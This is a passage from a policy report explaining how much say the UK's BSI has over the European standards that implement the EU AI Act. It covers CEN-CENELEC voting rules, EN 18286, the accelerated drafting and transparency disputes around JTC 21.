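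The Greek headline means "coalition of the willing", and the compact may become just that if one of the great powers refuses to sign, which would defeat much of its purpose. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that Britain needs both the US and China to join. Narayan, the AI minister, gave a practical reason in October when he said that the open distribution of increasingly capable models makes it impossible to be "an isolated island". A developer outside the coalition could release a model that anyone inside it can download.

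The technical work could continue, however, even if a compact failed. Officials could take the institute's proposals to ETSI, as they did with the cyber security code, and a European standard does not need the agreement of the US or Chinese government.

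## What say the UK has over the EU AI Act's standards

BSI votes on the standards written for the EU AI Act, and British experts help draft them. But the standards bodies of the EU countries and their closest neighbours can adopt a text that BSI opposes.

### From the Act to a presumption of conformity

The Act's strictest rules are for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education and migration. A provider, meaning the company that puts such a system on the market, must manage risks, use suitable data, keep logs, allow for human oversight and reach an appropriate level of accuracy. The Act does not define what level is appropriate for a given product. It leaves such details to standards, as EU legislators have done since they adopted this approach for product safety in 1985.

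The process begins with a request from the European Commission to CEN and CENELEC, the two organisations in which national standards bodies write European standards. The Commission made its first AI request in 2023, before the Act had passed, and an amended one in 2025. Their joint committee, JTC 21, set up in June 2021, writes the drafts, and national bodies comment and vote on them. The Commission then assesses the result and, if satisfied, cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

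A harmonised standard has no legal effect until it is cited, as the European Commission told the European Ombudsman in reply to an inquiry. Once it is cited, authorities must presume that a system which meets the standard also meets the legal requirements the standard covers. This is called the presumption of conformity.

The UK has no part in the last steps. Commission officials use a checklist to judge whether the text's requirements are clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices and whether others can reproduce its tests. If the standards prove inadequate, the Commission can write its own "common specifications". Once a standard is cited, an EU member state or the European Parliament can formally object, and the Commission may then withdraw the reference.

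The outcome still affects British companies because the Act applies to providers anywhere in the world that place AI on the EU market, as the law firm Cooley explains. For example, a company in Leeds that sells German employers software for ranking job applicants will need a quality management system under Article 17 of the Act from 2 December 2027. The system must include written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring the software and for correcting faults.

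The company can buy the European standard on the subject, EN 18286, from BSI and set up its procedures to match. The Commission has cited that standard, so German authorities would start by presuming that the company complies with Article 17. The company may instead use its own procedures, but it would then have to show that they were good enough. Following EN 18286 would not show that the software ranks people accurately or fairly. The company needs other standards for that, and the Commission does not appear to have cited any by early December 2026.

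If EN 18286 requires records that a company has never kept, the company must pay to change its procedures. British firms therefore have an interest in having people who know their methods take part when JTC 21 drafts the standard.

### What BSI kept after Brexit

BSI is still a member of CEN and CENELEC. In June 2021 the two organisations' members agreed to rewrite their membership rules, which allowed BSI to move to a new category of full membership from 1 January 2022. CEN-CENELEC said the change would support "the UK's contribution to the European and international standards landscape".

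BSI lost little of its day-to-day role. According to BMTA's *BSI continues membership of CEN and CENELEC*, BSI kept its seat on the Technical Boards, which oversee the committees, and its rights to propose projects, run committee secretariats and nominate chairs. Only its representation in the governing bodies was to change. The right to nominate chairs is valuable because, as in SC 42, the chair judges whether a committee has reached consensus.

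The UK can also influence the Act's standards indirectly through SC 42. CEN's policy is to promote ISO standards and to write its own only when European market needs justify it (CEN-CENELEC, *Internal Regulations Part 1*, 2024). Under cooperation agreements with ISO and IEC, a text can go through international and European approval in parallel. ISO/IEC 5259-1:2024, on data quality for machine learning, became a European standard, and BSI now publishes it as BS EN ISO/IEC 5259-1:2025. In late 2025, Smith reported in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that another joint text, ISO/IEC 24970 on logging, was a few weeks from its ballot.

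Working through ISO/IEC suits the UK because BSI's vote in SC 42 counts as much as Germany's. A clause proposed by the UK can reach the EU market through an international standard without British officials negotiating with the EU. But the European standards bodies still have to adopt the text, and the Commission has to cite it before it carries a presumption of conformity.

### How the votes are counted

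The EU tightened the voting rules a year after BSI's new membership began. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2480* (2022), only "national standardisation bodies" may take the final decisions on standards the Commission has requested. The legislators explained that bodies from third countries could take part, but should not block a standard that those from the EU and the European Economic Area (EEA) support. CEN and CENELEC therefore reserve the final say for the bodies of the 27 EU states, Iceland and Norway, called EEA members below.

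In each ballot, CEN and CENELEC calculate one result for all members and another for EEA members alone, a method called "double counting". Their Technical Boards agreed the method unanimously, according to CEN-CENELEC's *The new EU Reg. 2022/2480 and its impact* (2023). BSI sits on those boards, so it presumably accepted the method.

The thresholds are in CEN-CENELEC's *Internal Regulations Part 2* (2026). In CEN, a draft passes a count if at least 55% of the members voting are in favour and their countries have at least 65% of the population of all the countries voting. CENELEC requires a simple majority of members and 71% of the weighted votes. Abstentions do not count in either. The two results combine as follows:

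| All members | EEA members only | Outcome | Must BSI adopt the standard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | Adopted | Yes |
| Fail | Pass | Adopted | Only if it voted in favour |
| Pass | Fail | The Technical Board seeks consensus; failing that, EEA members decide | Yes, if the standard goes through |
| Fail | Fail | Rejected | No |

EEA members can override BSI's opposition to a CEN draft even when Germany, their largest country, votes with BSI. The UK has 11% of the population weight in CEN, behind only Türkiye and Germany, and shares the top weighting in CENELEC. But suppose the UK, Türkiye and Germany all vote against a draft in CEN and every other member votes for it. The draft fails the count of all members because its opponents have 37.9% of the population. It passes the EEA count, where Germany is the only opponent, with 18.3%, so CEN adopts it.

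Now suppose that Germany, France and the Netherlands vote against a draft and everyone else, including the UK, votes in favour. The draft passes the full count with 72.9% of the population but fails the EEA count with 62.7%. CEN-CENELEC's *Voting policy* describes this result as "pending". The committee has two weeks to discuss the draft before it goes to the Technical Board, where BSI can argue for it. If the board cannot agree, its EEA members decide by weighted vote. British votes can therefore win at most a second discussion of a text that EEA members have turned down.

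The new rule probably changed less at CEN and CENELEC than Agence Europe (2022) suggested when it reported that third countries' standards bodies would "no longer be able to hinder" work requested by the Commission. When a standard that the Commission has not requested fails in the vote of all members, EEA members can still adopt it if it passes on their votes alone. Training slides in CEN-CENELEC's *Measures to comply with new EU Reg. 2022/2480 amending EU Reg. 1025/2012* (2023) describe the approval criteria for such standards as unchanged, and show that one voting policy previously covered both requested and unrequested standards. BSI therefore probably never had a veto. The new rule removed its chance to help pass a requested standard that EEA members did not want.

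As in SC 42, few clauses are decided by ballot, and EEA members have no reason to reject a good technical idea because it is British. But when a point is contested, everyone in the working group knows that the EEA members would win a vote, which weakens BSI's bargaining position well before any vote takes place.

### The duty to adopt

Full membership also obliges BSI to adopt European standards and withdraw conflicting British ones, normally within six months. This applies even if BSI voted against a European standard, as long as the draft passed both counts. BSI's vote alone cannot defeat a draft on the population count, so BSI would have to publish a standard that it alone had opposed.

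The exemption for a standard passed by EEA members alone is hard to obtain. The five members from outside the EEA together have 27.4% of the population, but they need more than 35% to defeat a draft in the full count. They would have to persuade at least one sizeable EEA country, such as Spain, to vote with them.

Once a European standards project has started, BSI is also barred from publishing a new British standard that could prejudice it. BSI can still adopt a published ISO or IEC standard unchanged where no European one exists. If British ministers wanted a distinctive national standard on a subject JTC 21 was covering, they would probably have to get it written outside BSI.

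In return, a company like the one in Leeds can follow the same standard in the UK and the EU. EN 18286 remains voluntary in the UK, and BSI's adoption of it does not make the AI Act part of UK law.

### Why ISO/IEC 42001 was not enough

The route through SC 42 failed in the case that mattered most to BSI. BSI had promised to champion ISO/IEC 42001, a management system standard that was an obvious candidate for meeting Article 17. The European Commission ruled it unsuitable because its concept of risk and the purpose of its management system differed from the Act's.

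ISO generally defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, usually those of the organisation using the standard. The AI Act defines it as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm. Suppose the recruitment software wrongly rejects a small number of disabled applicants. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the company has to assess the effect on those people, but it has considerable freedom to decide how much risk to accept. Under the Act, the company must control the risk to the applicants' rights, even if the fault doesn't reduce its sales.

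JTC 21 therefore wrote its own standard, EN 18286. Smith calls it "home-grown" and explains that "quality" in its title means compliance. A company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 will have done some of the groundwork, but its certificate does not give it a presumption of conformity with Article 17.

The Commission's decision moved the work from a committee where EEA countries have no special vote to one where they have the final say. The same could happen with other SC 42 texts, because ISO standards often leave choices to the user, while the Commission asks in its checklist for tests that give an objectively verifiable answer. JTC 21 had trouble meeting this request even in its own drafts. When about a dozen officials reviewed all of them in February 2025, one of the main problems they found was the level of detail in the technical requirements.

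### Faster drafting and later deadlines

JTC 21 fell well behind schedule. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and in October 2025 most of the standards were still unfinished. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, the Technical Boards decided that month that a small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive the drafts "for information and final comments". The aim was to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

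After that, each draft would go to Enquiry, a 12-week stage in which national bodies consult the public, send comments and vote. If the vote was positive, the boards would skip the eight-week Formal Vote that normally follows and leave the comments for the next version of the standard.

The ordinary rules allow a committee to skip the Formal Vote only if it has accepted no technical changes after the Enquiry. Under the October decision, BSI could submit a comment that everyone agreed with, and the standard could still be published without the change. Companies would then have to work to the uncorrected text until JTC 21 finished the next version. BSI would have little influence beyond voting against the draft, which is its weakest tool.

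EEA members keep more control, because CEN-CENELEC advises committees not to skip the Formal Vote if a draft passes the full count at Enquiry but fails the EEA count. The drafting group gains the most, and one British expert in it could have more effect on the text than BSI's ballot. CEN-CENELEC did not say in its announcement who the group's members would be or where they came from.

EN 18286 seems to have gone through the full procedure. The entry *prEN 18286* in iTeh's online standards catalogue shows that the draft went to Enquiry on 30 October 2025. A later entry, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), records that a formal approval vote closed on 11 June 2026, so national bodies probably got a final ballot.

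BSI published the British edition of EN 18286 on 23 July. It told customers in *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026) that the standard provided a presumption of conformity with the Act. This was premature because the presumption depends on citation, which took effect on 14 October according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules. *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, an article on the Spanish engineering site Ingenieros.es, describes EN 18286 as the first harmonised standard for managing the quality of high-risk AI systems.

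The Commission's request also covers data governance, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, cybersecurity and conformity assessment. JTC 21 is writing a standard on risk management too. The target date for the delayed drafts is the end of December 2026.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July and delayed the Act's high-risk rules. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, these rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as recruitment software, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products already covered by EU safety rules. The legal blog Data Protection Report (2026) describes the delay as time for the standards to appear. The Act's bans on certain uses of AI have applied since February 2025.

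The Commission cited EN 18286 about four months after its approval. At the same pace, a standard approved this December would be cited around April 2027, and the company in Leeds would have about eight months to adapt. The schedule is still tight, but the Omnibus gave stand-alone systems 16 more months, so the case for skipping a vote to save eight weeks is weaker than it was in October 2025.

### Who sits in JTC 21

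If influence over the standards is shifting from voting to drafting, it matters more who the drafters are. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman in 2025 that AI standard-setting was "heavily unbalanced and dominated by a few large companies". It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, and open the committee's minutes and working documents to the public.

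The complaint relied on two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice. In 2016 the court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law, and in 2024 it found an overriding public interest in giving people access to them. The campaigners argued that people who write law should do so openly.

The Commission answered that the rulings cover only standards it has already cited. It regards drafts and minutes as preparatory papers, and said it had to withhold them because disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. It also said it did not know whom the experts worked for. The committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each person, and the code of conduct restricts what participants may reveal about one another.

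In response to the charge that industry dominates the process, the Commission said that technical standards need industry expertise and that companies are their main users. It cited a survey of JTC 21's working groups, launched in March 2025, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The survey does not settle the matter, because an independent expert may be a consultant with corporate clients, a link the campaigners wanted disclosed, and outsiders cannot access the platform that holds the results.

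The Commission's better evidence is that Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, and that the European Trade Union Confederation leads a task group on inclusiveness. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* adds that the consumer organisation ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. The EU funds the standards work of all three, but the Commission concedes that such groups still struggle with the cost and length of the process.

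CEN-CENELEC said in October 2025 that JTC 21 had brought together the widest range of participants ever involved in European AI standards. It defended the small drafting group as a temporary way to balance speed with inclusiveness, and pointed out that the Enquiry would stay open to everyone. However, the same decision allowed the committee to leave comments from the Enquiry for a later edition.

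The ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, was evidently not satisfied, and on 27 November 2026 she asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Her requests are not binding. If the Commission did get the experts' affiliations published, outsiders could see how many of those BSI appoints work for British organisations and how many work for the London offices of American technology companies.
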